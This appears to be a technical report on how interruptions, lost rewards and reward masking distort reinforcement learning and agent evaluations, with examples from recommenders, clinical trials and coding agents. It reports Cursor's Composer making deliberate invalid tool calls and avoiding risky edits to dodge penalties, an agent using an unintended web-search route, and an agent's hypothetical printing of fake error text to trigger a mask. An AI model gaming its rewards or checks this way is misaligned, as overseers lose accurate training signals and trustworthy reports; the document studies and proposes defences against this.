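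Suppose one policy version mostly shows X and another mostly shows Y, and the operator compares them in the two-day test above. The version that shows X wins by about 0.10 to 0.09, even if both versions learned from good data and neither had any information about the coming outage. If the operator runs many such tests and builds each new version on the last winner, the surviving versions will increasingly be those whose rewards arrive before the count stops.

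#### Context swapping and its limits

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so that each agent inherits the results of another's choices. Cooperating then mostly helps the next agent to arrive, so selection no longer rewards it. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

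Swapping did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where showing users a topic makes them more interested in it and users who like what they see visit more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further, and swapping did not noticeably reduce this effect. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable there because the copies diverge, so a policy that suits one group of users may not suit the next.

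Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran this simulation with 100 random seeds. Swapping slowed the change in users' interests at first but led to more change by the end. The swapped recommenders eventually became more accurate, and an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues had more success when the selection step scored each recommender as though users' interests had never changed. This reduced the change without much loss of accuracy, but some remained because even random recommendations shifted interests a little.

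Swapping could make front-loading before interruptions worse. Suppose an operator moves users to a different policy version every day and scores each version by the clicks its current users make. Y's readers come back a day later, so their later clicks count for whichever version they have been moved to. The version that showed Y gets 0.04 and the other version gets the remaining 0.10. Swapping removes the reward for actions whose benefits come later, as Krueger and colleagues intended, but a patient recommender needs that reward.

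#### How operators choose in practice

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 participants from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The participants mostly agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

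This is good evidence that early measurements usually get the direction of an effect right, and it makes severe front-loading through selection less likely. But at 10,000 tests a year, a 5% rate of disagreement would still change 500 decisions, and the exceptions seem to be the cases that matter here. Facebook switched off several quality checks in its ranking for a random group of users, and the checks on clickbait and pages full of advertisements made the most difference. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years they were less active, so if an outage had ended the test after a month, the results would have favoured removing the checks.

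One participant also warned about teams that try to raise engagement at seven days by sending a notification every seven days. People designed that behaviour and timed it to a measurement rather than an interruption, but a learner that had access to the date and was scored the same way could presumably find it too.

Sigerson and colleagues do not discuss outages, so applying their findings to tests that span an outage is an inference. The case that a recommender would front-load before planned downtime rests on the derivations above and on simulations, not on field measurements.

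### Language-model agents near a limit

More direct observations of hurrying come from language-model agents. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's history fills the window, the harness usually replaces older parts with a summary (compaction), and the agent continues. An agent that expects its work to end when the window fills may submit whatever it has, much as the learner above takes a reward of 1 at 1:45 am.

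The coding company Cognition described behaviour of this kind in 2025, when it rebuilt its agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) credits Cognition with the term "context anxiety" for the change in the model's behaviour near its token limit. An engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, similarly reports that Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as it approached its own estimate of the limit. Compaction alone didn't solve this, so the engineer had to clear the context window completely and give a fresh agent written notes on the task. The later Opus 4.5 no longer needed these resets, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes them as "dead weight".

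These accounts are first-hand, and the companies had good reason to get them right because they were building products around the model. But they are still anecdotes, and Anthropic does not report in its posts how often the model stopped early or how much work it left undone.

#### Measurements of context anxiety

Igbinedion and colleagues tried to measure the effect with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 12 disks take 4,095. They gave six models puzzles that fitted within their token limits and used a panel of language models to find reasoning that described the task as too long. Models gave up for this reason in 5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 73% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) of their failed attempts. The share was only 11% for Sonnet 4.5, the model that had made the behaviour well known.

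Attempts with such complaints were 15 percentage points less likely to succeed, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. Models that complained also overestimated their token use by 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that the overestimates cause models to give up. This is plausible, but they asked for each estimate after the model had finished, so giving up might also have caused the overestimates.

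The puzzle is also a poor match for front-loading. The models were far from any real limit, and correct answers with complaints were 54% longer than those without, whereas rushing should have made them shorter.

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, by Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), comes closer to deployment conditions. They tested four recent models on research questions and machine-learning tasks, each with a tool for compacting its own history. The harness sent a warning when the context window was nearly full. With a 64,000-token window, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded by giving its answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history and kept working.

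Opus had some reason to answer early, because the window was a hard limit and a run that repeatedly failed to fit within it counted as a wrong answer. But Opus also had a tool that would have let it continue, and it used the tool in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others. On the research questions with small windows, it did worse than when the harness compacted the history automatically. Early answers probably explain some of this gap, but Devoto and colleagues did not separate their effect from other causes.

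This is consistent with Anthropic's report that the problem went away in Opus 4.5, because Anthropic's harness compacted the history in the background, while Devoto and colleagues told the model that space was running out. Changing the instructions also made a large difference. The standard prompt told models to consider compacting only once the window was 85% full. When Devoto and colleagues removed this line, Opus started to compact regularly, and its first compaction typically came when a 128,000-token window was 16% full. Kimi's first compaction moved from 84% to 29%. With large windows, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction, apparently because they compacted early.

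#### Deadlines

The evidence on time limits is more mixed. *Late but Valuable* cites work in which reasoning models under time pressure stopped reasoning and answered wrongly. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that models negotiating against a clock adapted poorly when they were told the deadline only once, even though they had the information they needed to prepare for it. A vague reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching worked better than a countdown in seconds. An agent given the maintenance schedule may therefore not front-load unless reminded.

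#### Where the hurry might come from

None of these studies traces the behaviour to a misrecorded interruption. The models were not learning during the tests, so any error in credit assignment would have to come from their training.

Training could plausibly teach an agent to answer early before an interruption. Suppose that an agent in training is close to a limit and would be right 40% of the time if it answered now. Continuing would raise this to 70% if there were no limit, but half of the attempts that continue hit the limit and score 0, which leaves 35%, so answering early is the better choice. After release, the harness compacts the history instead of ending the attempt. The summary loses some detail, but continuing still succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that still answers early is following a habit it learned when hitting the limit meant scoring 0.

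Some training results fit this explanation. When Raoof and colleagues scored timeouts as 0, the share of attempts their agent finished roughly doubled. Devoto and colleagues suggest that Kimi K3 compacts early because its training penalized overly long attempts. Igbinedion and colleagues showed that further training can also weaken such habits. They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on successful solutions without complaints about length, and its rate of complaints on unseen five-disk puzzles fell from 28% to 12%.

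*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by a co-author of the 2020 paper, proposes giving language models the prisoner's dilemma test. It reports no results and says they would be hard to interpret, since a model that reads its goal in a prompt might cooperate only because it is imitating a character who would. Fine-tuning the model to care only about the current step would make the test cleaner.

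A similar experiment could show where the hurry comes from. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, scoring attempts that hit the limit as failures for one copy and removing them for the other. They could then send both copies the same warning in a harness that lets them continue.

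## Masking rewards: when it corrects and when it biases

Reward masking excludes chosen rewards or records from the learning update, for example by removing interrupted attempts. Masking can remove rewards falsely recorded as zero, but it also changes the mix of experience the learner trains on. If the excluded attempts would have gone worse than the rest, the learner's estimates will be too high. A policy that can trigger the mask may also learn to do so.

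### Four treatments of an affected record

Suppose a server fails while an agent is working, and the log has no reward for that attempt. The trainer has four options:

| Treatment | What the learner uses | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Score zero | The whole record, with a reward of 0 | The outcome really was worth nothing, or the policy caused the failure |
| Drop | Nothing | The interruption had nothing to do with the reward |
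| Impute | The record, with an estimate of the missing reward | Other data predict the missing rewards well |
| Mask in part | The transition from one state to the next, or only some of the updates | Part of the record is still sound |

Partial masking needs care in a value learner, whose target is r + γ × V(s′). Leaving out a missing r has the same effect as setting it to zero, so the software has to skip that value update or put an estimate in place of r. It can still use the transition to learn where the action leads. Masking only the actor's update, as Conrad and colleagues did with their drones, suits overrides because the reward is real.

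### When dropping is unbiased

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. Without interruptions it would succeed at 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, so its true success rate is 60%. Interruptions stop 5% of the easy attempts and 40% of the hard ones, perhaps because hard tasks take longer. Within each kind of task, the interrupted attempts are a random sample.

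| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Finished | 950 | 600 | 1,550 |
| Successes among the finished | 855 | 180 | 1,035 |

Dropping the interrupted attempts gives a success rate of 1,035/1,550, or 66.8%, because easy tasks make up too many of the finished attempts. Scoring the interrupted attempts as failures gives 1,035/2,000, or 51.8%. The inverse-probability correction divides each finished attempt's reward by the chance that an attempt of its kind finishes:

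estimate = (1/n) × sum over finished attempts of [reward / P(finished | kind of task)]

Here n counts all attempts, including the interrupted ones. Each easy success counts 1/0.95 = 1.05 times and each hard one 1/0.6 = 1.67 times. The weighted successes add up to 900 + 300 = 1,200 out of 2,000 attempts, which gives the true rate of 60%. MSN's propensity calculation works the same way, but uses the chance of showing an article instead of the chance of finishing.

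Dropping interrupted attempts needs no weights if every attempt is equally likely to be interrupted, whatever its reward would have been. It is also unbiased within each kind of task here, because the finished attempts still give the correct rates of 90% (855/950) and 30% (180/600). A trainer that compares attempts only with others at the same task, as GRPO does, therefore avoids the error behind the 66.8%. But it learns less from hard tasks, which supply 39% of the finished attempts instead of half.

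*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for value functions. Off-policy evaluation means using the logs of one policy to estimate how well another would do. If the chance that a record is missing depends only on the recorded history, a value function fitted only to the remaining records still converges to the right answer. Statisticians call such data missing at random, even though the chance of a gap may vary greatly from one recorded state to another.

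As with small propensities, the weights become noisy when few attempts finish, and if none finish, there is nothing to weight.

A worse problem arises if failing attempts run longer than successful ones at the same task. Suppose interruptions stop 10% of the hard attempts that would have succeeded and about 53% of those that would have failed. Interruptions still stop 40% of hard attempts overall, but 270 of the 600 that finish are now successes. Weighting by kind of task then gives a success rate of 67.5% instead of 60%.

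### When the reward affects its own chance of being recorded

In that last case, the rewards are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a gap depends on the unseen reward even after accounting for the recorded data. Wang and colleagues point out that the observed data alone can't show whether this is happening. To tell, the operator has to know something about how records get lost.

Suppose a shop makes an offer to 2,000 visitors and 800 of them buy, a rate of 40%. The log fails at busy moments and loses 600 of the 800 purchases but only 400 of the 1,200 refusals, leaving 200 purchases and 800 refusals. The next day, 80% of buyers and 20% of the others visit again, and a separate system records who returns.

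These return visits are what statisticians call a shadow variable. It has to meet two conditions:

- Once we know the reward, the shadow variable tells us nothing more about whether the log kept it.
- Among the recorded cases, the shadow variable is related to the reward.

Of the 1,000 visitors with no record, 560 came back. If x is the share of them who bought, then

0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.56

which gives x = 0.6, so 600 of them bought. The shop can read the 80% and 20% from its surviving records, because the first condition means that the same rates hold for the lost ones.

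| Treatment of the 1,000 missing rewards | Estimated purchase rate |
|---|---|
| Score zero | 10% |
| Drop | 20% |
| Predict from recorded visitors with the same return behaviour | 25% |
| Use return visits as a shadow variable | 40% |

Ordinary prediction does badly because it is trained on the same biased records. Among visitors who returned, half of the recorded ones had bought something, compared with 86% of the unrecorded ones.

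Wang and colleagues use the shadow variable to estimate the chance that each record survives, which in this example is 25% for a purchase and 67% for a refusal. They then weight the surviving records as before. The method is for records that stop altogether, as when a patient leaves a study.

Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, study the case in which only the reward is missing and the log still shows the next state. They use the next state as the shadow variable, so the operator needs no extra data. In place of weights, they fill in each missing reward with a "bridge function" b, chosen so that

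average of b(state, action, next state), given the reward, state and action = the reward

In the shop, b is 4/3 for a visitor who returns and −1/3 for one who doesn't. It averages 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 for buyers and 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0 for non-buyers. Neither 4/3 nor −1/3 is a possible reward for one visitor, but over the 1,000 missing visitors the values of b add up to the correct 600 purchases.

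The method also requires that every combination of state, action and reward has some chance of appearing in the log, and that the next state carries enough information to separate all the reward levels. With three possible rewards, for example, a shadow variable with only two values isn't enough.

Both methods did well in simulations. Wang and colleagues made simulated subjects more likely to drop out when their rewards were high, and ran each test 250 times:

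| Subjects | Method | Bias | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Drop | −0.60 | 90% |
| 500 | Weight with a shadow variable | −0.02 to 0.02 | 96–98% |
| 1,000 | Drop | −0.61 | 82% |
| 1,000 | Weight with a shadow variable | −0.02 to 0.00 | 93–94% |

More data reduced the dropping method's apparent uncertainty, but its estimate was still wrong. When the gaps depended only on recorded data, its bias was just −0.03.

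They also took 4,490 complete hospital records of patients with sepsis and cut some short, more often when the patient was in better condition. For one learned treatment policy, the value was 2.16 with the complete records, 1.44 with dropping and 2.23 with weighting. But dropping lowered the values of all four policies they compared by between 0.57 and 0.72 and did not change their ranking, so it would still have identified the best policy.

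Wei and colleagues removed about 20%, 40% or 80% of the rewards in their simulations. Their method's error kept shrinking as they increased the data from 64 to 2,048 trajectories, while the errors of a weighting method and an uncorrected method levelled off. They also deleted rewards from the records of 13,943 sepsis patients, and their method had the lowest bias on those records. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat, because the simulations satisfied its main assumption and the researchers had to adapt the weighting method, which was designed for a different kind of gap.

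That assumption is a problem for many interruptions. It requires that, once we know the reward, state and action, the next state does not depend on whether the log kept the reward. A failure that affects only the log probably meets this requirement, but an outage that also changes what happens next does not. If the shop's outage had annoyed customers and halved return visits among those it affected, from 560 to 280, the same equation would give x = 0.13. The estimated purchase rate would then be 17%, a worse estimate than we would get by dropping the missing rewards.

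### Outcomes that an interruption cuts short

Some rewards are durations, such as how long a customer keeps a subscription. If an interruption cuts the record short, the log shows only that the customer stayed at least until then. Statisticians call this censoring. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) shows that censoring biases the usual propensity-weighted estimates even when the interruptions are unrelated to how long customers would have stayed.

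Let S be the probability that a customer stays beyond day 30, and G the probability that the record is still running by then. The log shows a customer as active after day 30 only if both are true, so the measured share is S × G and

bias = S × G − S = S × (G − 1)

The bias is never positive because G, the fraction of records still running, can't exceed 1. If 80% of customers stay and 75% of records are still running, only 60% of customers appear in the log as staying. Dividing by G restores the 80%, but the estimate gets noisier as G gets smaller.

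Dropping the censored records does not solve this, because even interruptions that occur at random times are more likely to cut off long attempts than short ones. In the earlier example of 10-minute and 60-minute answers, with one failure an hour on average, the true average is 35 minutes. The answers that finish average about 25 minutes, and treating each failure as the end of the answer gives an average of about 24.

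Kubota and colleagues tested the correction on data from Starbucks's loyalty app, with artificial censoring that depended on customers' demographics. It cut the mean squared error of a propensity-weighted estimate from 216.7 to 11.8. The correction had a much smaller effect when they trained policies to choose offers that would get customers to make their next purchase sooner. It shortened the average time to purchase only from 39.6 to 39.4 with one method and from 39.1 to 38.2 with another. As in the sepsis data, the missing outcomes distorted the estimated values far more than they affected the choice between actions.

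### When behaviour affects what the learner sees

A policy can often affect whether its reward reaches the log. For example, a delivery robot may drive out of range of the sensor that records its deliveries. A monitored Markov decision process models this by adding a second process, the monitor, to the usual states, actions and rewards. The monitor has its own state, which the agent's actions may change. At every step the environment produces a reward, and the monitor either reveals it or marks it as unobserved.

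*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any rewards, but its goal is still to maximize the total of all rewards, seen and unseen, minus any penalty for monitoring. A trainer that drops the unseen rewards changes this goal.

Unseen rewards also interfere with exploration. Many learners start with a high estimate for every action and lower it when the reward is smaller than expected. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to fetch the large coin without pressing the button. But an optimistic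 learner goes to the nearer coin, sees no reward, keeps its high estimate and returns to the same coin every time. They propose regularly sending the agent to whatever it has tried least, even if that looks like a bad choice.

Some rewards may never be observable. Kazemipour and colleagues imagine a path that leads to either a snake or a treasure, where the agent can never see which. Their algorithm tries hard to observe every reward and assumes the worst about any it still hasn't observed after enough attempts. This protects the agent from the snake, but it may make the agent miss the treasure.

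*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) directly compares three treatments of unseen rewards. A simulated robot gains 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for overwatering. It sees these rewards only when it requests monitoring, for which it loses 0.2 points per step. The best policy is to water the plants correctly without requesting monitoring, but the robot has to request it at first to learn this.

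| Treatment of unseen rewards | When the trained robot asked for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Score zero | At every step |
| Drop | Only when watering |
| Impute with a learned reward model | Almost never |

The robot that used a reward model collected the most reward, and its results varied little across ten runs. Treating unseen rewards as zero makes watering a dry plant look worth 0 without monitoring and 0.8 with it, so the robot trained that way accepted a penalty to see rewards it would have received anyway. This explains why it requested monitoring while watering, but not why it also did so while moving around.

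The reward model could handle some situations in which the robot never saw a reward, by generalizing from similar ones. But it could also generalize wrongly and cause bad behaviour. To reduce this risk, Mohammedalamen and Bowling sample several reward models and train the policy on the average of the most pessimistic ones.

### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learned to exploit a mask while in service. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded every example with an invalid call to a tool, which Composer uses to read files and run commands. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

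Dropping the broken calls isn't neutral, even though it neither rewards nor punishes them. Suppose a policy has two actions, and on a certain kind of task it makes a real attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. Attempts succeed 20% of the time, earning a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. With a baseline of zero, their average advantage is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

The policy computes these probabilities from a score for each action, called a logit. When it makes an attempt, the policy gradient changes the logit of the broken call by the step size times the attempt's advantage times −P(broken). With a step size of 1, the average change is

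0.9 × (−0.6) × (−0.1) = +0.054

The logit of a real attempt falls by the same amount, so the probability of a broken call rises from 10% to about 11% in one step. Every penalty on real attempts therefore makes broken calls more likely, even though broken calls never receive a reward.

If the trainer gives broken calls a reward of −1, they contribute 0.1 × (−1) × 0.9 = −0.09. The total change is then −0.036, so broken calls become rarer.

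The trainer can also remove the average push by computing the baseline separately for each task from the surviving attempts. Here that baseline is −0.6, so successes get +1.6 and failures get −0.4. These average to zero over the surviving attempts, so the logit of the broken call has no tendency to rise.

This protection is incomplete, because an agent often finds out partway through a task how well it is going. Suppose half of the attempts at a task start well and then succeed 80% of the time, while the other half start badly and succeed 20% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, the task's baseline is 0.5, so attempts that start badly have an average advantage of −0.3 from that point on. If the agent breaks off 10% of these attempts with an invalid call, the logit of that call rises by 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027 when an attempt is going badly. The same logit falls when an attempt is going well,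 so the agent learns to break its tool calls when it expects to fail.

If the agent eventually broke off every attempt that was going badly, the success rate in its training statistics would rise from 50% to 80%, while the share of tasks it actually solved would fall from 50% to 40%.

Jackson and colleagues also describe a subtler case, in which Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Without intervention, edits would have become much rarer. The researchers noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. An edit that Composer never makes has much the same effect as a record that the trainer drops, even though no mask was involved here.

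They do not say how often Composer used either trick. Their fix for the broken calls may also penalize the model for invalid calls that are not its fault. In Song and colleagues' example, a parser cuts off a correct call, and this rule would count that against the model.

### Running interrupted attempts again

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with interrupted attempts, and they often rerun them. *Handling Errors* describes the options in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. By default, Inspect stops the evaluation at the first error. If the evaluator chooses to tolerate errors, Inspect leaves failed attempts unscored unless set to score them. It can also retry them, but the guide warns that this may distort the results, because if certain inputs trigger a bug in the agent, retries give the agent extra chances on those inputs. The guide recommends checking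 whether the retried attempts have significantly different results from the rest.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) uses a stricter rule in an evaluation of coding agents from September and October 2026. If a technical failure makes it impossible to complete a block of tasks, Rodionov discards and reruns the whole block, including the tasks that had already finished. A block might be the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line work. An agent tends to run longer when it is struggling, so a technical failure is more likely to interrupt those attempts. Replacing only the interrupted attempts would therefore give the agent a second chance mostly where it was doing badly.

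For example, suppose 20 attempts start together on one server. Half of them would succeed after one hour and half would fail after five. The server crashes after three hours, when the 10 successes have finished and the other 10 attempts are still running. If the evaluator repeats only those 10, about 5 will succeed, and the measured success rate will be about 15/20, or 75%. Repeating all 20 gives the correct 50% on average.

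The rule works here because the crash would have hit the block whatever the agent did. It doesn't help if crashes hit each attempt separately. Suppose each attempt runs on its own machine, which crashes at random once every 20 hours on average. An attempt that would succeed after one hour then finishes 95% of the time, and one that would fail after five hours finishes 78% of the time. If the evaluator repeats each interrupted attempt until it finishes, the measured success rate is 55%. Repeating the whole block until every attempt finishes also gives 55%, because the evaluator still accepts only results in which no long attempt was interrupted by a crash.

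The solution in that case, as with DeepSeek's interrupted answers, is to resume the attempt. Rodionov's software usually does this by restarting the controlling program and continuing the saved conversation in the same environment. Only five units had to be replaced. In three of them, some tasks never started because a server container took too long to launch. In a fourth, the model service ran out of capacity before the agent's first action in a game. The agent could hardly have influenced these failures, so the choice of rule probably made little difference to the published scores.

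Rodionov also excluded five blocks in which an agent had tried to search the web through a route left open by mistake, and could not afford to replace them. These exclusions did depend on the agent's own behaviour, but the search attempts occurred in only 15 of 8,424 task runs, so any bias is likely to be small.

### A rule for masking

A trainer should mask a record only for a cause the policy can't influence, and the evidence for that cause should come from the infrastructure. Whoever reports the results should give them twice, once with the masked attempts dropped and once with those attempts scored as failures.

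The two-action example provides a simple test of the first part. Broken calls again have a reward of −1 whenever the trainer keeps them:

| What the trainer drops | Average change in the logit of a broken call |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.036 |
| A random fifth of all records | −0.029 |
| Every broken call | +0.054 |

Random losses slow the learning down but leave its direction unchanged, while a mask that the policy can trigger reverses it.

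A policy may also influence its exposure to events that it can't cause or prevent, such as server crashes. Suppose it chooses equally often between a 10-minute and a 60-minute answer, and both have an average advantage of −0.6. Random failures remove 15% of the short answers and 63% of the long ones. If the trainer drops the failed answers, the logit of the long answer rises by an average of 0.25 × 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.37) = 0.072 per step, because more of the negative updates for long answers are lost. Dividing each surviving answer's update by its chance of finishing brings the average change back to zero. A mask for server crashes therefore needs this inverse-probability correction when attempts differ much in length, unless the system can resume interrupted attempts.

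The evidence for masking an attempt should come from the infrastructure because the agent controls its own output. If the trainer masked every attempt whose transcript contained the words "network error", an agent could learn to print them. A record from the machine that hosts the sandbox is much harder to fake. Pu and colleagues' test of whether the agent or the server caused a fault follows the same principle.

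Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on the mask. The difference can be large, since an audit in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found a sandbox failure in about 16% of early training attempts. Medical researchers already report results this way. *Efficacy, safety, and anti-inflammatory properties of the switch to a doravirine-based regimen* followed 134 older people with HIV who had changed drugs. After 24 weeks, the virus was under control in 107 people and not in 7, and results were missing for 20. Counting the missing results as failures gives a success rate of 79.8%, and excluding them gives 93.9%. The first figure is probably too low, because 13 of the 20 came back later and completed the study.

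The true rate often lies between the two figures, as it did for the easy and hard tasks, where the figures were 51.8% and 66.8%. But it can also lie outside them. For the shop that lost most of its purchase records, the figures were 10% and 20%, and the true rate was 40%. Counting every visitor with missing data as a buyer would have given 60%, so without further assumptions, the shop could conclude from its records only that the rate was between 10% and 60%.

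## Logs and control groups that separate interruptions from the policy

To mask a record for the right reason, an operator has to know why its reward is missing. A log of only actions and rewards doesn't show this, but a few more fields can. The operator can then use a control group to measure how much an interruption lowered everyone's rewards, whatever the policy did.

### A minimal log record

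Each field in this record prevents an error described in earlier sections:

| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Decision identifier | A reward gets attached to the wrong decision, or counts twice |
| Decision, event and arrival times | The joiner rejects a prompt click because it arrived late |
| Policy version | One version gets credit for another's results |
| Propensity | An action gets too much or too little weight |
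| Proposed and executed action | The learner judges its choice by the result of a different action |
| Fallback flag | The fallback's results count as the policy's |
| Reward status, with a reason | A lost reward counts as a 0, or nobody notices that the policy can trigger the mask |
| Incident identifier | Nobody can find all the records that one failure affected |

The reward status has four possible values. A reward is pending while its attribution window is open, and observed once the system has determined the outcome, even if it is 0. It is missing if the window closed while a fault prevented the system from determining the outcome, and masked if the operator excluded it.

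Take the reader from the earlier example, who sees an article at 14:25 and clicks at 14:30. The click log fails at 14:28, and the click reaches the joiner at 16:05. With a ten-minute window, the record changes as follows:

| Field | Before (14:26) | During (15:00) | After (16:05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | 8841 | 8841 | 8841 |
| Decision time | 14:25 | 14:25 | 14:25 |
| Event time | – | – | 14:30 |
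| Arrival time | – | – | 16:05 |
| Policy version | 212 | 212 | 212 |
| Propensity | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Proposed action | Article A | Article A | Article A |
| Executed action | Article A | Article A | Article A |
| Fallback flag | No | No | No |
| Reward status | Pending | Missing | Observed, 1 |
| Reason | Window open | Click log down | Late click |
| Incident identifier | – | 17 | 17 |

Without the status field, the joiner would have recorded a 0 at 14:35. The click still counts for version 212 even if the site has since switched to version 213. The incident identifier stays on the record after the click arrives, because the learner may have made updates in the meantime. For the same reason, the software should save each column as a new entry and keep the old ones. If the recommender itself had failed and the page had shown the most popular article, the record would have no proposed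 action, a propensity of 1 and a fallback flag of "yes".

### Monitoring the toothbrushing trial

The team behind Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial, kept records of this kind and built a monitoring system around them. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, sort problems into three levels of severity:

| Level | Meaning | Example | Response |
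|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants suffer, or the data become unusable | The database fails to save a record | Alert and immediate repair |
| Yellow | The algorithm cannot learn or personalize properly | A request for sensor data fails | Alert and less urgent repair |
| Green | Later analysis would go wrong if nobody documented the problem | Another component fails to deliver prompts | Documentation |

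Fallbacks turn many red problems into yellow ones, because participants still get prompts while the team repairs the algorithm.

One yellow problem appeared as the trial grew. The algorithm requested data on app use more times per minute than the main controller, the program coordinating the system, would accept, so the controller returned empty responses. A check for unreadable data alerted the team, who found a more efficient way to make the requests. The check mattered because one of the algorithm's inputs was whether a participant had opened the app the day before. Software that treated an empty response as "did not open the app" would have recorded false information about the participant.

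A green problem arose because the controller did not wait long enough for the algorithm to produce everyone's schedule, so it sent blank schedules to some phones. Staff noticed on their dashboard that few participants had prompts scheduled, and the controller's developers fixed the fault the next business day. The automatic checks could easily have missed it because they were run on the prompts the algorithm had assigned, which were normal. To catch this kind of fault, an automatic check has to compare the proposed actions with the executed ones.

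The green label is hard to justify on grounds of harm, since participants went without prompts. Trella and colleagues apply red and yellow mainly to faults of the algorithm, and this fault was outside it. An operator who wants to protect users should probably set severity by a fault's effect on them, though classifying faults by their source may be a sensible way to divide work between teams.

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, add incidents from MiWaves, a 122-participant trial of an app to reduce cannabis use. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's list did not change to match, so some participants received treatments meant for others. Later, the algorithm ran out of memory and crashed during a daily update. It restarted with the old parameters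 and updated successfully the next day. An analyst can use the saved time of that update to assign the day in between to the right policy version.

For later analysis, the Oralytics team saved the raw sensor data behind each reward, every version of the policy, code changes and the random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so the same seed and probability reproduce the same choice. The team also kept separate tables of all scheduled actions, the actions that phones carried out, and the data used in updates.

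The separate tables were necessary because each morning's schedule overlapped with the earlier ones. A decision on a participant's last day could appear in 70 schedules, with different probabilities. The current policy chose the actions for the first two weeks of each schedule, and a coin toss chose the rest. The policy's probabilities stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, so no record could get a weight above 5.

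Another useful field gives the first policy version that learned from each record, so the team can see which version a wrong record first affected. The published tables have no fallback flag or incident identifier because the team documented incidents separately. An analyst can't identify fallbacks from the probabilities, since a fallback's coin toss has the same 0.5 probability as an ordinary schedule entry for the distant future.

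### Reconstructing past decisions

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) presents a workflow based on experience from these trials. Its central test is whether a team can rerun the algorithm on the logged data and get the same decisions and updates. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams tested the updates by recomputing the model's parameters after each update and checking that they matched the log.

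In HeartSteps, an earlier trial, analysts could not reconstruct the probabilities behind some of the algorithm's decisions. The algorithm decided five times a day whether to suggest physical activity, based partly on recent step counts. When counts arrived late, it used estimates, but the system did not log them, and the real counts later filled the gaps. Ghosh and colleagues recommend storing the estimate and the real value separately.

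They also recommend recording times on the device, since transmission delays distort the times recorded by a server. Policy versions should identify the code as well as the parameters. During the MiWaves pilot, for example, developers fixed a bug that had given the algorithm the wrong time of day. Two decisions made with the same parameters could differ because one came before the fix and the other after it.

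Even a complete log has limits. The Oralytics toothbrush had no storage, so some data were permanently lost when its connection failed. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the maker of a commercial fitness tracker may change how it counts steps without telling anyone. If the new software counts 10% more steps, a learner rewarded for steps will seem to have improved. The operator's log would not record the cause, but a control group would show the same jump.

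### A frozen control group

To set up such a control, the operator randomly assigns some users to a frozen policy, a copy that no longer learns. Both groups experience the same outages and holidays, so the change in the control group's reward estimates the shared shock, the change that would have happened without further learning.

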